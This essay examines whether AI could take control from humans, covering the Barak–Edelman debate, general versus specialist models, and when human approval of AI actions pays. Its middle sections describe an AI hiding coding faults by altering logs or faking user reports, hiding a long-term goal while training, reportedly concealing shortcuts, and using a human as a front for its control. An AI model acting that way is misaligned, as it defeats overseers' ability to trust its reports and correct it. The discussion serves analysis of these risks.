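*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (November 2022), makes the fullest case that humans can keep the top role. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields. But on whether AI could take control of the world from humanity, they think the relevant contest is between AI systems that pursue long-term goals and humans assisted by other AI systems.

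Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Work with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its merits, such as software, a scientific paper, or a bridge design that engineers can test for stability before construction. With a long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until the company has tried it.

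Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term AI is different from the one between tools and agents. A self-driving car acts without asking anyone, but they count it as short-term AI. Under their argument, a company could therefore replace nearly all its staff with agents, as long as a person chose the strategy.

They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser has to explain how a decision would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, and the chief executive would decide. The AI head of the second could choose a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of an enormous tree of possible replies. The firm would benefit only if everyone followed the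 strategy blindly for years.

Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but they think an AI chief executive would have at most a small advantage over a human one. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI in the job, since people disagree so much about whether even a human chief executive is any good.

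### How far skill can see ahead

The smallness of that advantage rests on unpredictability. Weather forecasts show the pattern that Barak and Edelman have in mind. Suppose an error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a limit L. If the initial error is e, the forecast is useful for

T = 2 × log₂(L/e) days

Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. To gain another 20 days, forecasters would need measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. Beyond some point, an elaborate model predicts no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman argue that economies and companies are also so sensitive to small differences that extra skill eventually stops helping, though they don't claim that either meets the formal definition of chaos.

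Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the essay that this misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed bounds, the starting conditions eventually stop mattering, because every starting point leads to the same long-run spread of outcomes. Wealth and technology, however, have kept growing, and humanity is still far from the limits that physics must eventually impose on them. An early advantage in resources could therefore last, and even increase.

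Barak replied that one can split the future into a trend that a fairly simple rule captures and noise that nobody can predict, and that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy answered that events happen on many timescales at once, so a planner can start from the slow changes and work back to what it should do now.

Barak's reply is stronger on forecasting than on competition, because a company can profit from growth without foreseeing the future. If one firm grows by 12 per cent a year and another by 10, after 30 years the first is 30 times its original size and the second about 17 times. The first firm could achieve this without knowing what year 20 would bring, just by making slightly better decisions each year. Another commenter made the related point that, because the future is so hard to predict, an AI system seeking power might skip elaborate plans and simply accumulate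 money and influence, which would help with almost any goal. Even below-human planning ability might be enough for that.

Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed this way than ambitious people with short-term AI systems of their own. He thought the same safeguards might work against both. That is a good answer if the human-led firm can grow as fast as its rival, but the unpredictability of the distant future doesn't show that it can. Whether it can depends on whether the human chief executive makes this year's decisions as well as a machine would.

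### What the scores of leaders show

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance test scores, reported by Dal Bó and colleagues, as evidence that great intelligence matters less in leadership. The table gives some of the average scores for men in well-paid or prominent jobs.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the general average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
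| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 250 employees or more | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests.

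Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called this the weakest part of the essay. He replied that leaders also need experience and other kinds of mental ability, and that companies don't choose leaders perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that one should expect modest average scores when a job calls for several rare qualities at once, even if more intelligence always helps.

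A simple calculation supports that. Suppose a chief executive's performance is the sum of nine independent traits, including intelligence, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the sum is √9 = 3. Somebody three standard deviations above average at the whole job therefore has a total of 9, or an average of 1 per trait. Boards that chose perfectly would hire people about as intelligent as the economists in the table, but extra intelligence would still be just as valuable. A machine that equalled such a person on the other eight traits but scored 10 on intelligence would have a total of 18, or six standard deviations above average.

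The Swedish data also contain some evidence for the other side. A commenter cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which used the same data and found that chief executives' cognitive ability rises with their company's assets and their pay, although the effect is not very large. Edelman conceded that this might be the essay's weakest point and that good evidence is hard to find. He added that human leaders might use short-term AI to supply any intelligence they lack.

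Other commenters objected to drawing conclusions about machines from differences between people. They argued that human abilities fall within a narrow range, so even if a score of 140 is little better than 120 for running a company, that doesn't tell us much about a system far beyond both. Barak agreed that he couldn't rule out a jump at some much higher level, but saw no evidence for one. He compared intelligence to computing, where a computer complex enough to run any program is limited by the resources of the whole system rather than the complexity of each part. He thinks humans crossed a similar threshold long ago and have since advanced by combining many minds.

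Kosoy pointed out that two computers can run the same programs at vastly different speeds. Barak answered that the comparison should be with a human who uses AI for the fast work. This is probably the right comparison, but it makes the human chief executive's own ability, and hence the Swedish scores, much less relevant.

### Short tasks and long-term aims

A company could keep a human chief executive and still lose control of its AI engineers. Barak and Edelman think this unlikely because of how developers train AI. If an AI receives a reward only for finishing a job of H steps, and each step has a probability p of ruining the job, the AI succeeds with probability (1 − p)^H. With a 1 per cent risk per step, it completes a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts, so it has very few successes to learn from. Developers therefore have good reason to train on short tasks. A system rewarded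 separately for each task has no reason to fail one on purpose to do better on later ones.

Christiano agreed that AI's advantage over people will probably be greatest in short, well-defined work. But an AI can have a long-term aim without being unusually good at long-term planning, and he described how short tasks might produce one:

1. A company wants its AI to write good code. Reading the code misses faults, so the company runs it and rewards the AI according to measured results, such as what users report in the first hour.
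2. Some behaviour scores well because it hides trouble, for example by altering the logs or faking user reports.
3. The company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI to stop.
4. The AI learns either not to tamper with the measurements, or not to tamper in any way that the company would eventually discover. In the second case, it now has a reason to care about what happens long after the task is over.

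He guessed, "wildly", that there was a 40 per cent chance of serious problems with tampering if developers kept to roughly the methods of 2022. He gave about a 25 per cent chance to a more direct route, in which an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and protects it by performing well, since training mostly changes systems that perform badly. Edelman found this plausible but speculative, and thought it would have to happen very consistently to defeat their argument.

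In response to the coding example, Barak suggested dividing the work among three AIs. One would propose a feature and name the measure it should improve, a second would write the code, and a third would be rewarded for finding faults. He also suggested that a company might stop training an AI on the results of its live work, so that the AI has no stake in them. Edelman added that an AI that fakes its results, like a dishonest employee, costs its employer money, so the employer has a reason to deal with it. Another commenter feared that companies would adopt whatever made the visible problem disappear, since that is cheaper than finding out whether the AI has become honest or just more careful.

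Later events support Christiano on the early steps. The shortcuts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly hid are close to his second step, and Cursor's training on customers' reactions is what Barak advised against. These cases show that companies don't reliably keep to the arrangement that was supposed to make human leadership safe, though neither shows an AI acquiring a long-term aim.

### Real and nominal control

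Christiano welcomed Barak's division of work, but compared the human in charge to someone who knows nothing about software or logistics overseeing the senior engineers building Amazon. Each engineer cares only about looking good that day. They propose changes, criticise one another's proposals and suggest tests, and the overseer has to decide who is right. Christiano doubted that a layperson could settle such arguments. People usually manage to rely on experts because they have built up trust over many years.

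Another commenter asked how easily a human with an AI adviser would become an AI with a human attached as a "peripheral". Barak replied that chief executives are rarely the smartest people in their companies, yet they don't become peripherals of their smartest engineers. He also noted that people choose leaders largely for seeming to share their interests, so an AI would have to be much better than a human candidate to win the same trust. This is a good reason to expect humans to keep the title of leader. But as Kosoy pointed out, an AI could use a human as a front, and it would easily find volunteers if the job brought wealth and status.

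The problem can arise without any deceit. One commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day if he did nothing else, and that an AI could read about 30 million times as much. A mind that could read even 100 times more than the human should do better, if the human's judgement still determines the strategy. If the AI systems' combined analysis already determines it, the human is superfluous and the company has in effect built a long-term AI out of short-term ones.

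Some decisions avoid this dilemma because they are about what people want. Analysis can't tell the bicycle company's owners whether they would rather make cheap bicycles for commuters or expensive ones for racers. But few people can spell out everything they want in advance. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify all the plans and sub-goals a job requires, so she gives the agent an end goal instead. An agent told to make a cheap bicycle may then decide how safe the bicycle should be.

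Control is real when the person's decisions can change what the system does, and nominal when the system would do much the same whoever signed the papers. To have real control, a person must be able to do three things:

1. Understand the options. She needn't follow every calculation, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman note that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists generations to reach. But she must know what each option would lead to and what the orchestrator left out. If all five bicycle designs use the same battery, she hasn't chosen the battery.
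2. Refuse them. The legal right to say no is worth little if refusing would bankrupt the company, or if the next proposal will arrive after the decision is due. She needs time and at least one tolerable alternative, which may simply be to do nothing.
3. Replace the orchestrator. The company needs its own copy of the records, control over the permissions, and another system or team that could take over. If only the orchestrator knows which supplier makes which part, dismissing it stops production. A replacement built on the same underlying model may also repeat its mistakes.

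## Whether general models match specialists at their own tasks

The case for a generalist at the top depends on there being specialists worth directing. If one general model did every job as well as the specialists, a person could still run the company, but the company would have little reason to buy specialists. The most direct evidence comes from tests that give both kinds of system the same task. Few of these tests are fair, because the systems often differ in age or computing budget, and sometimes the developer of one system supplied the questions. "Specialist" can also mean either a model trained for one field or a general model with specialised software around it, and a test rarely shows how much of the result is due to the training and how much to the software.

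### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of OpenAI's systems. The main test was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students that has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for solving subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem.

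The specialist was o1-ioi. OpenAI took its general model o1, gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems, and added a procedure that its engineers had designed for the contest:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and the software grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The software ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests.
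4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks and dropping each subtask once a program had solved it.

At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-built procedure. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. They scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass that threshold.

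Results on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, were similar. Extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it to 2214, but o3 reached 2724. o3 had learned to do some of what the engineers had designed by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

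This is good evidence that a specialist's lead can disappear when the next general model is released. It is weaker evidence against specialisation, because o3 also received much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. A version of o3 with its own contest training might have scored even higher.

A specialist model set the record two years later. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that was trained for contests and run during IOI 2026. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the contest supervised it. It used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips at once. For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, submitted 10 per round, and used the scores to improve the next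 batch.

The same models' results on a single attempt at the 2025 problems give a different picture of what the contest training achieved.

| Model | Type | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |
| Ultra, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions | Contest specialist | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| Ultra, trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | Contest specialist | 50.7% |
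| Nano, trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | Contest specialist | 48.5% |
| Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Nano | General | 21.7% |

Each specialist learned from a general model's solutions and scored lower than that model. Ficek and colleagues don't report a run of GLM-5.2 with the same chips and five rounds, so the record may be due more to the computing budget than to the specialised training.

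The results for Nano are better evidence for specialists. Nano uses 3 billion parameters at a time and Ultra uses 55 billion. After contest training, Nano scored slightly above Ultra, which had not had this training, on the IOI problems and slightly below it on two other programming tests. Specialisation therefore let a small model roughly match a general one from the same family that uses 18 times as many parameters, which is mainly an advantage in cost.

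### Medicine

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that GPT-4, a general model, matched or beat models with medical fine-tuning on standard tests when used with Medprompt, a prompting method from 2023. Medprompt left GPT-4's parameters unchanged. It showed the model similar examples, had it reason step by step, and asked each multiple-choice question several times with the answers in a different order. The result cast doubt on developers' earlier expectation that medical AI would need medical training.

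Most of those tests were exams. In June 2026, two studies compared general models with OpenEvidence, a specialised product that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital group NYU Langone conducted one of them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes that study and the dispute that followed. The other study was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

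| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors' questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Judges | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 US states, matched to questions by specialty |
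| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers side by side |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

For each system, Feng and colleagues report the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38 per cent of direct comparisons of the two, and rated Claude's answer equal or better in the other 62 per cent.

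Each study took its doctors' questions from users of a product it tested, or of a closely related one, and each time that product's side won. Doctors may take different kinds of question to different products. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

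Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the doctors, and only 149 of the 12,000 it emailed completed the survey. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which may explain part of its low score. In the NYU study, AI models judged the answers to another 500 questions from public tests, and peer reviewers worried that the general models had seen the answers in training. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, claiming they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

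Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test whose questions did not come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14.1 points instead of 24.7, so the source of the questions seems to explain some of its lead but not all of it.

Smaller tests have had mixed results. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, and general models between 5.6 and 7.8. *Battle of the Bots* ranked 15 systems on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. The medical tool OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant Copilot came top, with other general models close behind.

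A specialised product can also need more time and computation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were modestly more accurate than the plain language models, but in some settings used over ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. A hospital might accept this for a difficult diagnosis, but probably not for checking a drug dose.

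### Law and finance

Legal research, like medicine, consists largely of written questions and answers. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). None of the market leaders in legal research products took part, as *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, so the strongest specialists may have been missing.

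Legal products have had a clearer advantage in avoiding invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier research in which commercial legal products gave false information on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, and general models did so on at least 58 per cent. The figures come from separate studies with different questions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Newer general models haven't steadily closed the gap, as the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

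The commercial products in that research search a legal database and give the results to a language model before it answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested how much search tools help general models. It gave the models 413 legal questions, once with the tools and once without, and passed an answer only if it met every requirement. Removing the tools lowered the pass rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring model with tools still did better than the highest-scoring model without them. The most important specialised part in legal research may therefore be the database and its search software, both of which a general model can use.

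General models are improving at legal work, though how fast depends on how strictly the work is marked. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64 per cent in early 2023 to 89 per cent in October 2026. On the stricter Legal Research Bench, the best pass rate was only 55 per cent that month, up from 48 per cent in July. On another test, from the legal AI company Harvey, the best general model met about 83 per cent of the requirements. If a piece of work had 10 requirements and failures were independent, such a model would meet all 10 only about 16 per cent of the time. Legal products that catch the remaining mistakes could therefore still be useful.

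In finance, the best-known early specialist was BloombergGPT, which the data company Bloomberg trained in 2023 on general text and 363 billion fragments of financial text. It did very well on the financial language tests of the time. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports that, in research since then, financial training helps considerably with simple tasks, such as judging whether a news story is good or bad for a company, but doesn't make a model as good as the leading general models at complex reasoning.

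A test of error detection shows how quickly such training can become obsolete. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in financial documents, using F1 scores, which fall if a model misses real errors or reports false ones. The specialist Dianjin-R1-7B scored 15.81 per cent, compared with 9.85 per cent for the general model its developers fine-tuned to make it. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of nearly the same size, scored 39.99 per cent, a gain over the older general model about five times as large as the gain from financial fine-tuning. However, the specialist's developers had trained it on related tasks such as answering questions, and a model trained specifically to find errors might have done better.

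*FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a specialised system beat the best general model on 220 investment research tasks. The company Samaya's in-house system scored 56 per cent. The general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2 per cent with freely available software around it and cost about 2.2 times as much. The phrase "in-house" suggests that Samaya helped to design the test. The researchers concluded that the surrounding software strongly affected both quality and cost, which fits the results in law.

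In all three fields, the specialised products that do well seem to owe much of their success to better sources and software. Their lead over general models may already be smaller than these tests suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top models on its index of general ability in November 2026, and both are newer than any general model the doctors judged in June. But developers of specialised products can usually switch to a newer general model too.

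### Chess, proteins, weather, speech and robots

Specialists have had a firmer lead on tasks where text captures little of the relevant information. The chess program Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and evaluates them with a small neural network. A language model can read and write chess moves as text, but it generates text far too slowly to search on that scale.

General ability may not predict which language model is best at chess. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) ranked models by general ability and compared that ranking with their results on individual questions from five tests. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median correlation was 0.728, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098. Developers could therefore greatly improve a model's general ability without making it much better at chess.

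General models trained on text lack the data they would need to match specialists at predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. Each shape is a list of coordinates for thousands of atoms, and a model couldn't reconstruct those coordinates from articles about proteins.

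Weather forecasting also depends on numerical calculation. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) was trained on about 40 years of global weather records and calculates a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures that DeepMind tested. The conventional forecast came from a physics simulation, so the test compared two specialised systems. A chatbot can explain a forecast, but it would be poorly suited to calculating the pressure at a million points around the globe.

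Specialist models are less secure in speech, because the sound carries language. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) was a specialist model that transcribed recordings. By 2024, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a general model, to take in speech and answer aloud. A small transcription program still has an advantage on a telephone or in a call centre, where it must keep up with the speaker and process many hours of audio cheaply.

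Robot control requires both general knowledge and speed. Understanding "put the apple next to the cup" takes general knowledge, and in 2023 Google DeepMind fine-tuned a general model of images and text to produce a robot's movements directly. Keeping hold of the apple takes speed. A controller that corrects its grip 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A large model that takes half a second to respond would drop the apple before making its first correction.

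These examples, apart from Zhu's, are from 2020 to 2024. They are better evidence of why specialists led in these fields than of how large their lead is now.

The form of the data is the best guide to where a general model will have trouble. Doctors type their questions and lawyers cite written cases, so a model trained on text starts with much of the relevant material. Specialised models' lead in protein structure could shrink if developers also trained general models on atomic coordinates, as they have done with sound.

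Easy simulation favours specialists less reliably than one might expect, because automatic scoring helps anyone with the computing power to use it. Chess programs can train against themselves, as AlphaGo did in Go, because a computer can score every game. A computer can also score a program written for a contest, and OpenAI used that kind of reward to train the general model that overtook the company's own specialist.

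A limit on response time protects specialists in a different way, because a more accurate answer is useless if it comes too late. Large models are getting faster, but so are small ones on the same chips.

### The argument for small models

Even where a general model is as accurate as a specialist, the specialist may be cheaper. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most of an agent's requests to its model are fairly simple, yet developers send nearly all of them to one large general model. A coding agent might ask a model to name a file or put an error message into a standard form. According to the paper, a small model can do such tasks just as well and costs much less to run.

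The paper describes how a company could convert an existing agent to use small models. The company records the agent's requests, removes private information, sorts similar requests into groups, and fine-tunes a small model for each group. The large model still handles requests that need broad knowledge or difficult reasoning. The company repeats the process as new records arrive. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases.

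Researchers at Nvidia made the 2025 argument. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, and it also publishes small models. Wider use of small models could raise or lower demand for its chips, because each request needs less computing power but customers may make many more requests.

The Nano results support the argument for tasks where a computer can check the answers. The finance results point to a maintenance problem, because a company that had fine-tuned the older model would have had to start again from the newer one to keep up. Drexler's calculation that many small models can be trained for the price of a large one is little help to such a company, which needs to know whether one specialist will recover its cost.

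### How long the saving lasts

Suppose a company pays $0.020 each time a general model sorts a customer complaint. A specialist model that cost $90,000 to build and $0.002 per call to run would save $0.018 per call and pay for itself after 5 million calls. If the general model's price then fell to match the specialist's $0.002, the specialist would no longer save money. If the company had made only 3 million calls by then, it would have recovered at most $54,000 of the $90,000.

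The result therefore depends on how fast the price of a given ability falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The factor is almost 32 for the most capable models and only about 1.7 for the least capable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a fragment of text) fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks.

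Zhu finds a much slower decline. He adjusts list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 for the ability of the models on sale, and finds that the adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of about 1.7. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 10 to 59 per cent, and his index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measure. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while a company with one fixed task can switch to the cheapest model that does it well enough. But Zhu also followed the cheapest models above two fixed levels of ability, and their prices fell by only about 37 and 57 per cent a year. The studies also cover different periods and use different tests, so a buyer can't safely assume that prices will fall tenfold next year.

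To see what these rates do to the investment, suppose the general model's price falls smoothly by a factor of r each year while the specialist's stays at $0.002. After t years the general model costs 0.020/rᵗ dollars a call, and the saving ends when rᵗ = 10. If the company makes V calls a year, its total saving up to that point is:

V × (0.018 − 0.002 × ln 10) / ln r, or about 0.0134 × V / ln r dollars

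The last column below gives the V at which this equals $90,000.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Time until the saving ends | Calls a year needed to recover $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 3.6 million |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 10.8 million |
| 10 times | 1 year | 15.5 million |
| 32 times | 8 months | 23.3 million |

At today's prices, a company with 10 million calls a year would recover its investment in six months. If the general model's price fell tenfold a year, the company would save about $58,000 before the price advantage disappeared, leaving $32,000 of its investment unrecovered. With the same price drop, a company with 20 million calls a year would still recover its investment, but in about five months instead of three.

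The specialist's price would probably fall too, because cheaper chips help both kinds of model. If both prices fell tenfold a year, the specialist would stay ten times cheaper, but the saving in dollars would still shrink, and the company would need about 11.5 million calls a year. Prices also tend to move in steps, so a company could lose most of its saving in a single month. In Zhu's data, half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, two months when new models arrived.

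These rates all describe the price of tokens or of reaching a given test score, but the company pays to have complaints sorted. The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If tokens became ten times cheaper but a newer model used ten times as many for each complaint, a call would still cost $0.020 and the specialist would keep its full price advantage.

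A newer model can also need fewer tokens to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell to about a third in eight months, even though each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks across the market but couldn't establish whether it rose or fell. His data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he also had to apply to earlier months. He cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but he can't test it because his data cover only 14 of the 87 models it is based on. A company deciding whether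 to build a specialist would learn more by running a few thousand of its own complaints through the newest cheap general model, and repeating the test before spending the $90,000.

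## What human approval costs and what it adds

As models get cheaper, people's time makes up more of the price of a finished job. If a model sorts a customer complaint for $0.002, and a clerk on $30 an hour spends ten seconds checking the result, the check costs about 8 cents, about 40 times as much as the sorting. Whether the check is worth paying for depends on how much a misdirected complaint costs the company and how often the clerk would notice one.

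### The break-even rule

Human approval pays when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Let e be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, k the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each error, and c the cost of a review. A company should keep approval if:

e × k × L > c

Suppose reviewing an action costs $15 and cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Reviewing 100 actions costs $1,500 and prevents three errors, so it pays only if an error costs more than $500. Now suppose a better agent errs only 1 per cent of the time, and the reviewer still catches 60 per cent of errors. Because there are fewer errors to catch, the same $1,500 prevents only 0.6 errors, and review pays only if an error costs more than $2,500.

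Approval also causes delay, and reviewers sometimes reject actions that were correct. Let d be the cost of waiting, f the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects, and M the cost of each wrong rejection. The rule becomes:

e × k × L > c + d + (1 − e) × f × M

If the wait costs $5 per action and the reviewer rejects 2 per cent of correct actions at a cost of $50 each, the right-hand side rises from $15 to about $21. With the better agent, approval is then worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $3,500.

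The share of errors the reviewer catches, k, is the hardest quantity to measure, because a company can't count missed errors it never learns about. If she actually catches 15 per cent of errors instead of 60, the threshold is about $14,000.

### Whether people improve on the AI

A company deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs to know whether the AI would do better alone, not only that most people do better work with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human approval.

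The analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its AI systems are old, and few of them were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

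| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both periods, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The second row for 2026 is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

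The 2024 analysis also separated decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks such as writing or making images. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creation. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving an agent's actions is a decision task, even if the agent is writing a report, because the approver chooses between yes and no.

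Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. The combination beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
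| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. With the hotel reviews, people did only slightly better than chance, and they probably overruled the AI in the wrong cases.

In the 2026 analysis, results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason to give people the parts they know more about than the AI, instead of asking them to check everything.

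The experiments are a seriously limited guide to the value of human approval because they measured average performance, whereas a company may keep a reviewer mainly to prevent one very expensive mistake. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of an agent's work could still be worth her wages if she stops the agent from deleting the customer database.

### Advanced chess

Chess shows how a person's contribution can change as the machine improves. In advanced chess, which the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced after losing to Deep Blue, players consult chess programs, or engines, during the game. Gwern describes several stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the game to engines but still often won by choosing among the moves that different engines suggested. From around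 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

Other accounts agree that engines alone eventually overtook teams of humans and computers, but don't support Gwern's date. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a blog post on Chess.com, attributes the 2005 tournament win of two amateurs with three ordinary computers to their knowing when to trust each machine. It dates the engines' overtaking of such teams to the mid-2010s, well after Gwern does. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which players could use computers without restriction, so Gwern's turning point falls while such tournaments were still being held.

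The two dates may describe different events. Human mistakes could have started to decide games in 2007 while good teams were still slightly stronger than an engine alone. Either way, people remained useful for years after engines could beat them, but eventually stopped being so.

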